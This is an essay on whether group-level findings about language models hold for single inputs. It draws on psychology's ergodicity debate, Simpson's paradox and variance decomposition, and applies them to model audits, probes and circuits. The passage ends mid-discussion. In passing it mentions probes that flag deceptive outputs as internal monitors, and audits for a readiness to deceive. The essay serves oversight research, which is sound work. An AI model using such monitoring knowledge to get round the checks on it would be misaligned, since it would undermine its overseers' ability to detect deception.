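# Should model auditing be idiographic? Non-ergodicity arguments applied to language model analysis

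## Group findings, single cases and model audits

A statistic can be true of a group and false of every member of it. Psychologists have argued over this for decades, because they mostly want to understand individuals but get most of their results from groups. Language model research may have a similar problem. Researchers test a model on hundreds or thousands of texts and report an average, and anyone using that average then has to decide what it implies for a single text.

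The usual illustration is typing, an example that *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) takes from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across people, typing speed and errors are negatively correlated, because experienced typists are both faster and more accurate. Within one person, the correlation is positive, because people make more mistakes when they type faster than usual.

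In an invented example, a practised typist gets 2% of words wrong at 80 words a minute and 3% at 90, while a beginner gets 6% wrong at 30 words a minute and 7% at 40. When the four measurements are pooled, faster typing goes with fewer errors, although each typist makes more errors at the higher speed. A manager who relied on the pooled result and told the beginner to type faster would get more mistakes. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, explain that variation across people combines the changes within each person with the stable differences between people. In typing, the stable differences (mostly skill) are large enough to outweigh the changes within each person.

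Good data support the claim about differences between people. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), a study of 168,000 volunteers, found that faster typists generally make fewer errors. The claim about a single person rests more on common sense, and Hamaker and Hoekstra say only that one can be "fairly certain" of it. In psychiatry, researchers have measured both group differences and changes within individuals. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study of 30 individuals, each examined separately, in which the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. An average may not even describe most of the group. If people fall into two clusters, the mean can lie in the gap between them.

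### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

The ecological fallacy is the error of applying a statistic that holds for a group to the individuals in it. Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data, which leads to error only if someone misreads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. The entry gives a medical treatment as an example, using numbers from the 1951 paper by Simpson that gave the paradox its name.

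| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment seems to help both men and women when the sexes are analysed separately, but to have no effect when they are pooled. Men recover more often than women with or without treatment, but they make up only 13 of the 40 treated patients, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones. Each group's overall recovery rate is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by their numbers, so the treated group's rate is closer to the women's lower rate. If both groups had contained the same share of men, the pooled data would also have shown a benefit.

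A tester who puts the same questions to a language model before and after a change has equal weights by construction, so a full reversal of this kind cannot occur, but an average can still hide damage. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training models against one kind of social bias made other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no worsening, but when the analysis took context into account, fairness had degraded significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox. "Dilution" might be a better word, since harm in one sort of context is enough to produce it if the other contexts stay level or improve.

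### What "idiographic" means

Psychologists who stress the difference between groups and individuals often call for "idiographic" research. The German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband introduced the word, together with its opposite, "nomothetic", in an address at Strasbourg in 1894. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains that he wanted to classify sciences by the kind of knowledge they seek rather than by subject matter. Nomothetic inquiry looks for general laws and treats particular things as instances of them, while idiographic inquiry tries to give an account of one particular thing. A scientist can study the same object either way, and the right choice depends on the purpose.

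The American psychologist Gordon Allport popularised the words "nomothetic" and "idiographic" in personality research from 1937, but changed their meaning. According to Robinson's *Looking Back* (2012), Allport used "nomothetic" for measuring traits across many people and "idiographic" for studying how a single personality is organised, though he never developed a method for the latter. Psychologists then came to treat the two as rivals. The words now stand for so many other contrasts, such as static and dynamic or quantitative and qualitative, that Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics*, judge them insufficient for classifying research. They prefer to ask separately whether a claim is about persons or populations, and how far it is meant to generalise.

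Early psychologists had two ways to reach a general statement. One, which Robinson traces to Francis Galton, pools data from many people and analyses the pool. The other, traced to Wilhelm Wundt, analyses each case separately and asserts a law only if the same pattern appears in every one. Pavlov studied conditioning in dogs this way. Allport applied the term "nomothetic" only to Galton's method, although Wundt's is closer to what Windelband had meant by it, a law common to all cases. The psychologist Peter Molenaar, whose 2004 manifesto called for an idiographic psychology, describes the neglected order of work as "first analyze, then aggregate", a slogan quoted in *A Behavioural Science of the Individual?*

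Idiographic research can be quantitative, and it requires more than an anecdote. Medical researchers run N-of-1 trials, which produce numerical results from a sample of one patient measured repeatedly. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes how to combine a series of such trials through partial pooling, which bases each patient's estimate on that patient's own data while also drawing on data from the others. One strange transcript from a language model is an anecdote, but running the same input five hundred times and counting the outcomes is fully idiographic work.

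People who look for individual differences can also mistake noise for individuality. The Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn’t Fit All* cites a review of clinical trials whose abstracts claimed 117 effects specific to some subgroup of patients. Researchers had tried to replicate five of these effects, and none held up. The same article describes a survey of more than 830 laypeople and social psychologists, who typically assumed that a group-level finding represents the majority of participants. Evidently, people trained in research methods make this assumption too.

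### From input to output

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text and normally leaves them unchanged while people use it. The input, or prompt, is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them using the weights and the lists for other tokens. These recomputed numbers are called activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it to the text, and the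 computation repeats until the answer is complete.

The same weights and the same input give practically the same activations and probabilities, but two runs can still end in different answers because each answer is sampled at random from those probabilities. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) writes the probability of output *y* given input *x* and weights θ as *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), and notes that a single answer may be far from typical for its prompt. A tester who samples each prompt once cannot tell whether a difference between answers comes from the wording of the prompts or from random sampling.

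Developers can read every weight in a model and still not know what it will do. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that many of AI's risks stem from this opacity, because people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on this problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms underlying the capabilities of neural networks, which include language models.

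Among other things, such researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that they think causes a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually find one by switching off parts of the network, or swapping in activations from a different input, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as honest and deceptive statements, records the activations each produces, and fits a formula that separates the two sets. A probe that runs while the model is in use, to flag individual outputs or conversations, is an internal monitor.

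A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for instance towards refusing requests. Researchers commonly compute it by taking the average activations on one set of inputs and subtracting the average on a contrasting set.

An evaluation doesn't require access to the model's internals. The evaluator gives the model a set of inputs, samples one or more answers to each, and has people or another model score the answers. Evaluations often contain fewer distinct questions than their size suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, used one set of 195 prompt entries that contained only 75 distinct prompts, counting paraphrases of a question as the same prompt.

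### What audits deliver and what people ask of them

In a model audit, developers or outsiders systematically examine a model for properties that matter for safety, such as a readiness to deceive users or to help with a crime. Auditors can use all the tools above, and their final result is usually an average over inputs.

In an example from Hamaker and Hoekstra, about 1% of a sample of teenagers say that they had a panic attack in the past two weeks. This does not mean that each teenager has a 1% chance of having one, since a few may have attacks often and most never. Similarly, an auditor who tests 1,000 inputs and finds a 1% failure rate may have a model that fails on each input about once in a hundred tries, or one that always fails on ten inputs and never on the other 990. A developer could block the ten inputs in the second case but would have no particular inputs to block in the first.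 The rate also depends on the reference population, meaning which inputs the auditor included and how often each kind appears.

A probe's accuracy is also an average, the share of labelled examples it classifies correctly. A probe with 95% accuracy on a test set can still be wrong about the one flagged conversation a reviewer is looking at. The averaging is easier to miss with circuits. Researchers commonly score each component by its mean effect over many prompts written for one task and keep the components that score highest. They call the result "the circuit" for the task, but it could be a composite of several mechanisms, each active on only some of the prompts.

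For some purposes, the average is what one needs. Phan and colleagues mention a health insurer that wants to know how far a new intervention against back pain reduces early retirement. The insurer pays the total bill, so whether the intervention works for a particular client is irrelevant to it. A company choosing between two versions of a model for the same stream of customers is in much the same position. But an investigator who has to explain one dangerous answer, or an operator deciding whether to suspend one user's account because a monitor went off, is more like a clinician with a particular patient to treat.

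Fisher and colleagues hold that group findings carry over to individuals only for ergodic processes, roughly those whose statistics within one case match the statistics across cases, and that human psychology is unlikely to be ergodic. Inputs to a language model could well be different. An auditor can rerun a model on the same input as often as the budget allows, and the model keeps no memory of earlier runs, whereas a psychologist cannot do this with a person. No single work seems to have applied the whole argument to inputs, though parts of it appear in psychometrics, studies of circuits and the statistics of evaluation. When does a finding averaged over many inputs hold for a single input, and what should auditors do when it does not?

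## When a group finding describes the individual

Physicists studying heat faced a version of this problem. To find the average speed of the molecules in a gas, they could in principle measure every molecule at one instant, or follow a single molecule for a very long time. A process is ergodic if both methods give the same value for the average and every other statistic. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) recounts how Molenaar brought the idea from thermodynamics into psychology to criticise the field for mostly measuring large samples of people once or a few times. In his 2004 manifesto, he wrote that the field lacked "the scientific study of the individual".

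Put formally, let *X*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the score of person *i* at time *t*, and compare two averages:

time average for person *i* = [*X*<sub>i</sub>(1) + *X*<sub>i</sub>(2) + … + *X*<sub>i</sub>(*T*)] / *T*

group average at time *t* = [*X*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *X*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + … + *X*<sub>N</sub>(*t*)] / *N*

The process is ergodic if one person's average over *T* moments and the average across *N* people at one moment approach the same number as *T* and *N* grow, whichever person and moment one picks. Variances, correlations and the rest of the distribution must match in the same way. A researcher could then learn the same things by studying many people at one moment or one person over time.

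### The two conditions

*On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) describes psychological data as a box, an image borrowed from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, with axes for persons, variables and occasions of measurement. A slice at one occasion holds everybody's scores at that moment, while a slice for one person holds that person's scores on every occasion. Standard psychological methods, such as analysis of variance, regression and factor analysis, pool across people and so describe how people differ from one another. The two slices share only one person's scores on one occasion, so there is no general reason to expect the same correlations in both.

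A theorem the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 gives the conditions under which a group finding describes the individual. For processes with normally distributed scores, Molenaar reduces these conditions to two, stationarity and homogeneity. Stationarity means that a person's average level stays constant, without trends or cycles, and that the dependence between scores at two moments is determined only by the time between them. Homogeneity means that every person in the population follows exactly the same dynamic model, the rule by which a person's present state follows from earlier ones. If either condition fails, the process is not ergodic.

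Learning, development and adaptation all involve change over time, so Molenaar concludes that many central psychological processes are not stationary, which is enough to make them non-ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman give the example of students learning to differentiate in a mathematics class, who are probably more frustrated in the first weeks than later. They add that whether a process counts as stationary depends on the time span and on how closely one looks. A student's frustration might be close to stationary within one week of the course.

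Homogeneity can fail because people respond differently. Hamaker and Schuurman describe a study of schoolchildren in which some children tried harder after feeling in control of a task, while others relaxed and tried less. Homogeneity can also fail when everyone responds the same way. In another of their examples, an imaginary researcher finds that each person he follows becomes less anxious, by the same amount, after a drink. He then surveys a large sample on a single evening and finds that people who have drunk more are more anxious, because people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are. These differences alone make the process non-ergodic, so a finding of non-ergodicity does not show that each individual needs a separate theory.

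### Why the correlations come apart

Suppose someone rates her low mood at 40 on a 100-point scale, when her own average is 50 and the group's average that day is 30. Her score is below her own average but above the group's. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, an introductory article, attributes the difference between correlations within one person and correlations across people to this choice of reference point. The first kind uses deviations from the person's own mean, and the second uses deviations from the group's mean.

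The exact relation takes only a few lines to derive. Write each score as a person's own mean plus a deviation from it, so that *X* = *a* + *u* and *Y* = *b* + *v*, where *a* and *b* are the person's means and *u* and *v* are the deviations on the occasion of measurement. The covariance, which measures how far two variables move together before any rescaling, then splits into four parts:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*a*, *b*) + Cov(*a*, *v*) + Cov(*u*, *b*) + Cov(*u*, *v*)

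Deviations average zero within every person, whatever that person's mean happens to be, so the two middle terms vanish. The last term is the average, over people, of the covariance within each person. This leaves

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = E[Cov(*X*, *Y* | *i*)] + Cov(E[*X* | *i*], E[*Y* | *i*])

where E stands for an average and "| *i*" for "within person *i*". In words, the covariance in a cross-section is the average covariance within people plus the covariance between people's average levels. Variances split in the same way.

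Every person in a population can show the same positive correlation between *X* and *Y*, even though people with a high average on *X* tend to have a low average on *Y*.

| | Variance of *X* and of *Y* | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each person | 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Between people's averages | 5 | −4 | −4/5 = −0.80 |
| Cross-section (the sum) | 7 | −3 | −3/7 = −0.43 |

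Unlike variances and covariances, correlations do not add up. A researcher who measured everybody once would report a correlation of −0.43, although no individual's own correlation is negative.

Ellen Hamaker shows in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (2024) that the cross-sectional correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation within people and the correlation between their averages. Each weight depends on how much of each variable's variance lies at that level. In the table the weights are 2/7 and 5/7, which add up to one, so the result falls between 0.50 and −0.80. The weights add up to one only when both variables divide their variance in the same proportions. Suppose both correlations are 0.5, but nine-tenths of the variance in *X* and only one-tenth of the variance in *Y* lies between people. Both weights are then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and the cross-sectional correlation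 is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, lower than the correlation at either level.

Molenaar writes that when the ergodic conditions fail there is "no lawful relation" between the structure of the group and the structures of its members. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the covariance formula is a lawful relation that holds in any population with finite variances. But the formula cannot recover the members' structures from the group's. A cross-sectional correlation of −0.43 fits the population in the table and a population with no stable differences, in which everyone has a correlation of −0.43, equally well. Molenaar's warning is therefore correct for anyone who has only cross-sectional data.

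Repeated measurement of each person separates the two terms, but the within-person term is still an average across people. If the covariance between control and effort is +1 for half of the children in a class and −1 for the other half, the within-person term is zero, and a researcher who looked only at this term would conclude that control and effort are unrelated.

### The same data analysed both ways

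Fisher and colleagues measured the size of these gaps in six existing data sets in which people had answered the same questions, or worn the same sensors, many times. In one, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy volunteers rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. Another contained heart recordings from 69 people in a sleep study, with an average of 925 observations per person. The other four recorded the moods of people with personality disorders, patients waiting to start treatment in two clinical trials, and 535 Dutch volunteers who kept diaries.

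The researchers analyzed the same data in two ways, by person and by occasion. If the data are laid out in a table with a column for each person and a row for each occasion, each column is a study of one person over time, and each row is a cross-sectional study of everyone at once. For the symptom ratings, they picked 78 rows at random to compare with the 78 columns, and calculated a correlation for each row and each column. Differences between the two sets of correlations could not come from using different people or questionnaires.

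| Pair of variables | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Good and bad mood, personality disorders | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
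| Good and bad mood, depression trial | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| Good and bad mood, mindfulness trial | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.21 |
| Good and bad mood (low arousal), Dutch diaries | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| Good and bad mood (high arousal), Dutch diaries | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.22 |

Group and individual results differ most for the symptom pairs. Across people, worry and depressed mood have a correlation of 0.71. Within a person, the correlation averages only 0.40 and ranges from −0.11 to 0.89 depending on the person. Clinicians have used the strong group correlation to argue that anxiety and depressive disorders belong in one class, but Fisher and colleagues think this underestimates how much people differ. The covariance formula suggests that the gap comes from mixing patients with healthy volunteers in the sample. Patients tend to score high on both symptoms, which raises the correlation between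 people's averages. Measurement noise may add to the gap, because random error in a rating is larger relative to one person's ups and downs than to the differences between people.

The paper also reports no significant difference between the two methods' averages for 14 of the 15 variables. Arithmetic nearly guarantees this agreement, so it is little evidence that averages carry over to individuals. In a complete table, the average of the column averages always equals the average of the row averages, even if no two columns are alike. The tables had gaps, and for some samples the researchers used only a selection of rows, which could account for the small differences they found. Testing whether people share the same average level would require comparing the columns with one another.

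Similar caution applies to the paper's largest number, Fisher and colleagues' report that standard deviations were on average 7.85 times larger in the individual analysis than in the group analysis. For depressed mood, the group figure is 2.77 points on a 100-point scale. People in a sample that is half patients cannot differ by so little, so the figure must describe how much the group's average moves from one occasion to the next. Averaging over *n* people shrinks random variation by a factor of about √*n*. The personality disorder sample had 83 people, and √83 is 9.1, close to the reported ratios of 9.25 for good mood and 9.14 for bad mood. Most of the difference therefore reflects the number of people in each average.

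### How much of the spread is real

The paper's main result is that, across the nine pairs, correlations varied on average 2.84 times as widely from person to person as from cross-section to cross-section. To illustrate this, Fisher and colleagues note that only 68% of individual correlations fall in a range that should contain 99.7% of them based on the group data.

This ratio also depends on sample size. The same people appear in every cross-section, so the group-side spread shows how much the group's correlation drifts over time. *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN* (Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, 2019) calls this "within-sample temporal instability". With several hundred people in each cross-section, chance drift would shrink and the ratio would rise, even if no individual had changed. It would be more useful to compare the spread across persons with the spread that chance alone would produce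 if everyone had the same true correlation.

The standard error of a correlation *r* estimated from *n* independent observations is roughly (1 − *r*²)/√(*n* − 1). With *r* = 0.40 and *n* = 130, as for worry and depressed mood, this is 0.84/11.4, or about 0.07. The observed standard deviation of the correlations was 0.22. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.21, so sampling error explains very little of the observed spread.

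The observations were not independent, though. Someone who feels low at noon will probably still feel low at four o'clock, so 130 ratings contain less information than 130 independent ones. Chance alone would produce a spread of 0.22 only if the ratings contained as much information as about 16 independent ones. To account for this dependence, Fisher and colleagues predicted each rating from the previous ratings of both variables, then recalculated the correlations using the prediction errors. The spread for worry and depressed mood fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. For heart rate it fell from 0.22 to 0.13, so much of the apparent difference between people in that sample may have come from slow drifts in the recordings.

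Real differences between people's correlations still do not prove that their mechanisms differ. A healthy volunteer who almost never feels depressed has little variation in depressed mood, so he will show a weak correlation between worry and depressed mood even if a bad day would affect him just as it affects a patient. Comparing slopes (how many points depressed mood rises for each point of worry) would be less sensitive to this problem, though measurement error could still distort the results.

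How many individuals differ in direction from the group finding depends on the average correlation as well as the spread. If the true correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 3% of people have a negative correlation between worry and depressed mood, so the group finding has the right direction for nearly everyone and misleads only about size. For fear and avoidance, where the within-person average is 0.23, the same calculation gives about one person in seven. Fisher and colleagues worry about this pair because exposure therapy, the standard treatment for phobic avoidance, is based on the assumption that fear and avoidance reinforce each other. If a month of surveys shows no correlation for a patient, that is a reason to check whether exposure would work for them, though it does not show that it would fail.

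The sample with personality disorders is the most instructive, and Fisher and colleagues count it among the cases of agreement. Good and bad mood correlate at 0.01 across people and at 0.05, on average, within them. Comparing these two figures does not reveal how much the patients differ. Individual correlations have a real spread of about 0.21 around the within-person average, so only about a third of the patients have a correlation within 0.1 of zero. In many of the others, good and bad mood noticeably rise together, or one rises as the other falls.

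Whether such variation matters depends partly on what one intends to do with it. *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* criticises research that reports person-specific effects without asking how large a difference must be to matter. It recommends setting a range of effects that are practically equivalent to zero, then checking how much of the estimated distribution lies outside it. The limit of 0.1 used above defines one such range, and a clinician might reasonably choose a wider one.

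### Ergodicity by degrees

Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), object to the word "only" in Fisher and colleagues' claim that group findings carry over to individuals only for ergodic processes. Ergodicity guarantees that every statistic carries over, but a particular statistic can carry over without it. If the covariance between people's averages in the worked example is changed from −4 to 2.5 and the variances stay the same, the cross-section has a covariance of 3.5 and a variance of 7. Its correlation is then 0.50, the same as the correlation within each person, even though the process is not ergodic because people still have different average levels.

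A match that arises by luck does not justify an inference, but Adolf and Fried also describe a more dependable route. Researchers can often identify the differences between people that break homogeneity and control for them, after which the group and individual results agree. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence. In the original worked example, subtracting each person's mean from their scores is enough. The pooled deviations have a correlation of 0.50, which is again correct for everybody. Adolf and Fried therefore prefer to place processes on a continuum, according to how much conditioning they need before the group and individual results match.

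The strength of this reply depends on how much one has to control for. For the imaginary drinkers, one correction, for usual levels, is enough. For the schoolchildren, a researcher also has to know which of them relax when they feel in control, which requires either observing each child repeatedly or finding a trait that predicts the difference. If the corrections eventually single out one child, conditional equivalence still holds but no longer saves any work, because the "group" has one member. Adolf and Fried accept that how many corrections are needed, and whether the conditional result is still meaningful, will vary with the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

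They also warn against looking only at differences between people. Psychological data can mix effects within a day with effects from day to day, and an analysis that combines them will misdescribe both. For instance, exercise might leave someone tired the same evening but more energetic over the following weeks. A single correlation for that person would average over time scales and have the same defects as an average over people.

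Fisher and colleagues had accepted part of this in their 2018 paper. They described a continuum of scenarios and wrote, in discussing limitations, that models with covariates may help to separate non-ergodicity from unmodelled variation. The two sides disagree mainly about how demanding to be before trusting a group model. Fisher and colleagues avoided multilevel models, which estimate all the individuals together, because, they argued, these represent each person as a deviation from the group's estimate and so do not capture "true intraindividual variation". Adolf and Fried recommend statistical models that handle both levels in one analysis. With hundreds of observations per person, the approaches may work about equally well, but with ten or twenty, a separate estimate for each person will be mostly noise.

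### What experiments add

The discussion so far has concerned associations, but Molenaar and his followers often want to know about causes, such as whether worrying makes a person depressed. The difference between group and individual data matters in another way for causal questions. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) argue in *These are not the effects you are looking for* that within-person data are neither necessary nor sufficient for causal inference, although they can be very helpful.

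Their running example is whether being talkative makes people happier. Let *Y*<sub>i</sub>(1) be person *i*'s happiness tonight if she spends the day being talkative, and *Y*<sub>i</sub>(0) her happiness if she does not. The effect on her is the difference, *Y*<sub>i</sub>(1) − *Y*<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe it, since she will spend the day in only one of the two ways. But suppose that researchers assign many people to a talkative or an untalkative day at random. Then

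E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)] = E[*Y* | talkative] − E[*Y* | untalkative]

The first step holds because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The second holds because random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in how happy they would be under either condition, and because each person's actual happiness is her value for the condition she was in. The argument does not assume ergodicity, and researchers can estimate everything on the right-hand side by measuring each person only once.

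This result limits the ergodic critique. Suppose that in the worked example *X* raises *Y* within each person, by half a point for every point of *X*. The cross-section would still show a correlation of −0.43. But if an experimenter raised *X* for a random half of the population, *Y* would go up in that half, because random assignment breaks the link between *X* and people's usual levels. Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, hold that analyses across people provide no information for the individual except on rare occasions. That warning is defensible for correlations in observational data but too sweeping for randomised experiments, where the average effect is an average of effects that occur within individuals.

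The effect estimated in a randomised experiment is still only an average, as Rohrer and Murayama stress. Suppose that a talkative day makes 80 people out of 100 happier by two points and the other 20 less happy by three. The average effect is (160 − 60)/100, or one point, the same as if everyone had gained one point. An experiment that measures each person once cannot separate these cases by comparing group means. The average equals each individual's effect only if the effect is identical for everyone, an assumption that Rohrer and Murayama expect many psychologists would reject. Adolf and Fried make a slightly different claim, that randomisation allows researchers to interpret an effect as holding within "(the average) person". The average person is a statistical construction, and nobody in the example above gains one point.

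Following individuals over time does not by itself show what causes what. Someone may be more talkative and happier on days when she goes to a party, and the party alone could explain both. Looking at next-day happiness, after adjusting for same-day happiness, does not reliably help, because a party can make people talkative at once and happier for days. Within-person data do remove the influence of stable differences between people, such as age, upbringing or an extraverted personality, as long as those influences stay constant during the study. This is one reason why correlations within and between people differ. Rohrer and Murayama give another, which counts against within-person data. Some causes take longer to work than the study lasts, or hardly vary within one person during that time. A month of diaries would miss an effect that takes five years to build up, while a comparison between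 people might detect it.

The best evidence about individual effects comes from experiments that expose the same person to each condition several times. With people, these experiments are slow, and one treatment may alter the response to the next.

### Wrong, uninformative or misread

Failures of ergodicity do not usually make a group average a wrong estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure, though critics of group research tend to run this complaint together with others. The correlation of 0.71 between worry and depressed mood is a sound estimate for that mixture of patients and healthy volunteers. It is the right number for a doctor judging whether someone from a similar mixture who worries more than other people is also likely to be more depressed than other people. It would be wrong if applied to another population, such as one made up only of patients, where people's averages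 would probably differ less. Better sampling would fix that kind of error, and measuring each person a hundred times would not help.

Even a correct average can be uninformative about a member of the group, though this is a matter of degree. Suppose we had to guess the correlation between worry and depressed mood within a new person from the same population. Guessing the within-person average of 0.40 would typically leave an error of about 0.21, the real spread across people. Guessing the cross-sectional value of 0.71 would leave an error of about 0.37, because it is also above that average, and guessing zero would leave 0.45. The cross-sectional value is therefore better than assuming no relation, contrary to what Molenaar and Campbell's strongest wording suggests. For fear and avoidance, the cross-sectional value of 0.46 is no better than assuming no relation, because the within-person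 average of 0.23 is exactly halfway between it and zero.

Some group statistics have no meaning for one person, so we cannot ask how informative they are about that person. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) make this argument in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* about the claim that genetic differences cause 80% of the differences in height between people. The claim does not mean that genes supplied 80% of any one person's height. Heritability is a ratio of variances, so if an epidemic left only one survivor, there would be no variance and therefore no heritability, although the survivor's genes and height would be unchanged.

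The remaining complaint is that people misinterpret averages, even when these are correct and fairly informative. Borsboom and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychologist James Lamiell between what is true "of the average" and what is true "in general", meaning of each individual. Experimenters establish the first and often write as if they had established the second. Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, searched a year of articles in three highly cited journals for statements that draw conclusions about individuals from group averages without checking. They found such statements in the vast majority of papers in clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. Cognitive psychology had the highest rate, as they had predicted, because its theories usually concern mechanisms that everyone is supposed to share.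 Their count concerns how researchers phrase their conclusions, some of which may well be true of most individuals, though the researchers did not test this.

Most respondents to a survey by McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) thought that if an author uses a claim based on a group-level effect to support a general theory about people, the claim ought to represent most participants. Yet psychologists often do not report how many participants showed the effect. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, Speelman and McGann (2020) argue that they should.

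Borsboom and colleagues use a famous and much-disputed experiment to show how little information readers may get about individuals. People who had read words associated with old age took 8.28 seconds on average to walk away from the laboratory, against 7.30 seconds for a control group. The original paper did not report standard deviations, but its test statistic (*t* = 2.86 with 28 degrees of freedom) implies a standard deviation of about 0.94 seconds if each group had 15 members and walking times were roughly normal. In about 23% of random pairings, the person who had read the words about old age would then have walked faster than the person from the control group. Even this figure compares different people, because the experimenters timed each person under only one condition. They therefore could not count how many people the words had slowed down.

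## What plays the part of the person in a language model

The gap between group and individual findings involves individuals and the occasions on which researchers observe each of them. In psychology, these are people and moments. A language model has no obvious counterpart to either, and writers who have applied the terms "idiographic" and "nomothetic" to neural networks have mostly treated the whole model as the individual.

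Goree's *Is Deep Learning Research Becoming More Idiographic?* (2023) uses Windelband's terms to describe a change in machine learning research. Researchers used to study algorithms in general and prove guarantees about them, but many academics now study particular models, such as ChatGPT, that they could not afford to build. Goree thinks this work has more in common with idiographic disciplines such as history, and therefore needs what digital humanists call a digital edition. This would be a stable version of the model, published with its training data, its weights and the activations for every forward pass (one run of the computation from input to next-token probabilities). Scholars could use it to examine and explain individual interactions, so it would also help anyone studying single inputs.

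In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) calls the field "arguably nomothetic" because researchers want findings that hold across models even though they can only study particular ones. Trott proposes five ways circuits in two models might correspond: what they do, when they develop during training, where they sit in the network, how they relate to other components, and what geometric form they take. To test this, Trott examined attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in nine training runs of each of four small models. Heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at about the same stage in every run, after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied more. Trott adds in a footnote that findings could also vary across prompts. This matters for audits because a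 finding could hold in every model and still differ between prompts within each one.

### Five possible pairings

| Individual | Occasion | Homogeneity would mean | Stationarity would mean | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | An input | All models respond alike | Little, since inputs have no natural order | Homogeneity only, on a chosen set of inputs |
| An input | One sampled answer | All inputs have the same distribution of scores | Scores do not drift between reruns | Yes, both |
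| A question | One wording of it | All questions have the same distribution of scores over wordings | Little, since wordings have no natural order | Homogeneity only, given a rule for producing wordings |
| A text | One token position | All texts have the same statistics | Statistics do not depend on position | Yes, both |
| A conversation | One turn | All conversations develop alike | Statistics do not depend on the turn | Yes, both |

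An input that a tester runs many times best fits the role that the person has in the theory. Answers to different questions differ, so the comparison has to use a score, such as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on input *x*. Homogeneity requires *p*(*x*) to be the same for every input. Stationarity requires *p*(*x*) to be the same on the hundredth run as on the first, which is true by construction if the weights and settings stay fixed and each run starts afresh. Stationarity can fail if a company changes the model between runs without announcing it, a risk that Goree's stable edition would remove.

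Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores in the same way as the covariance formula for people. With scores of 0 and 1, the split is

total variance = Var[*p*(*x*)] + E[*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))]

The first term comes from differences between inputs, and the second comes from random sampling of answers to the same input. Wang notes that scientists outside computing usually cannot measure the second term directly, because people cannot start afresh.

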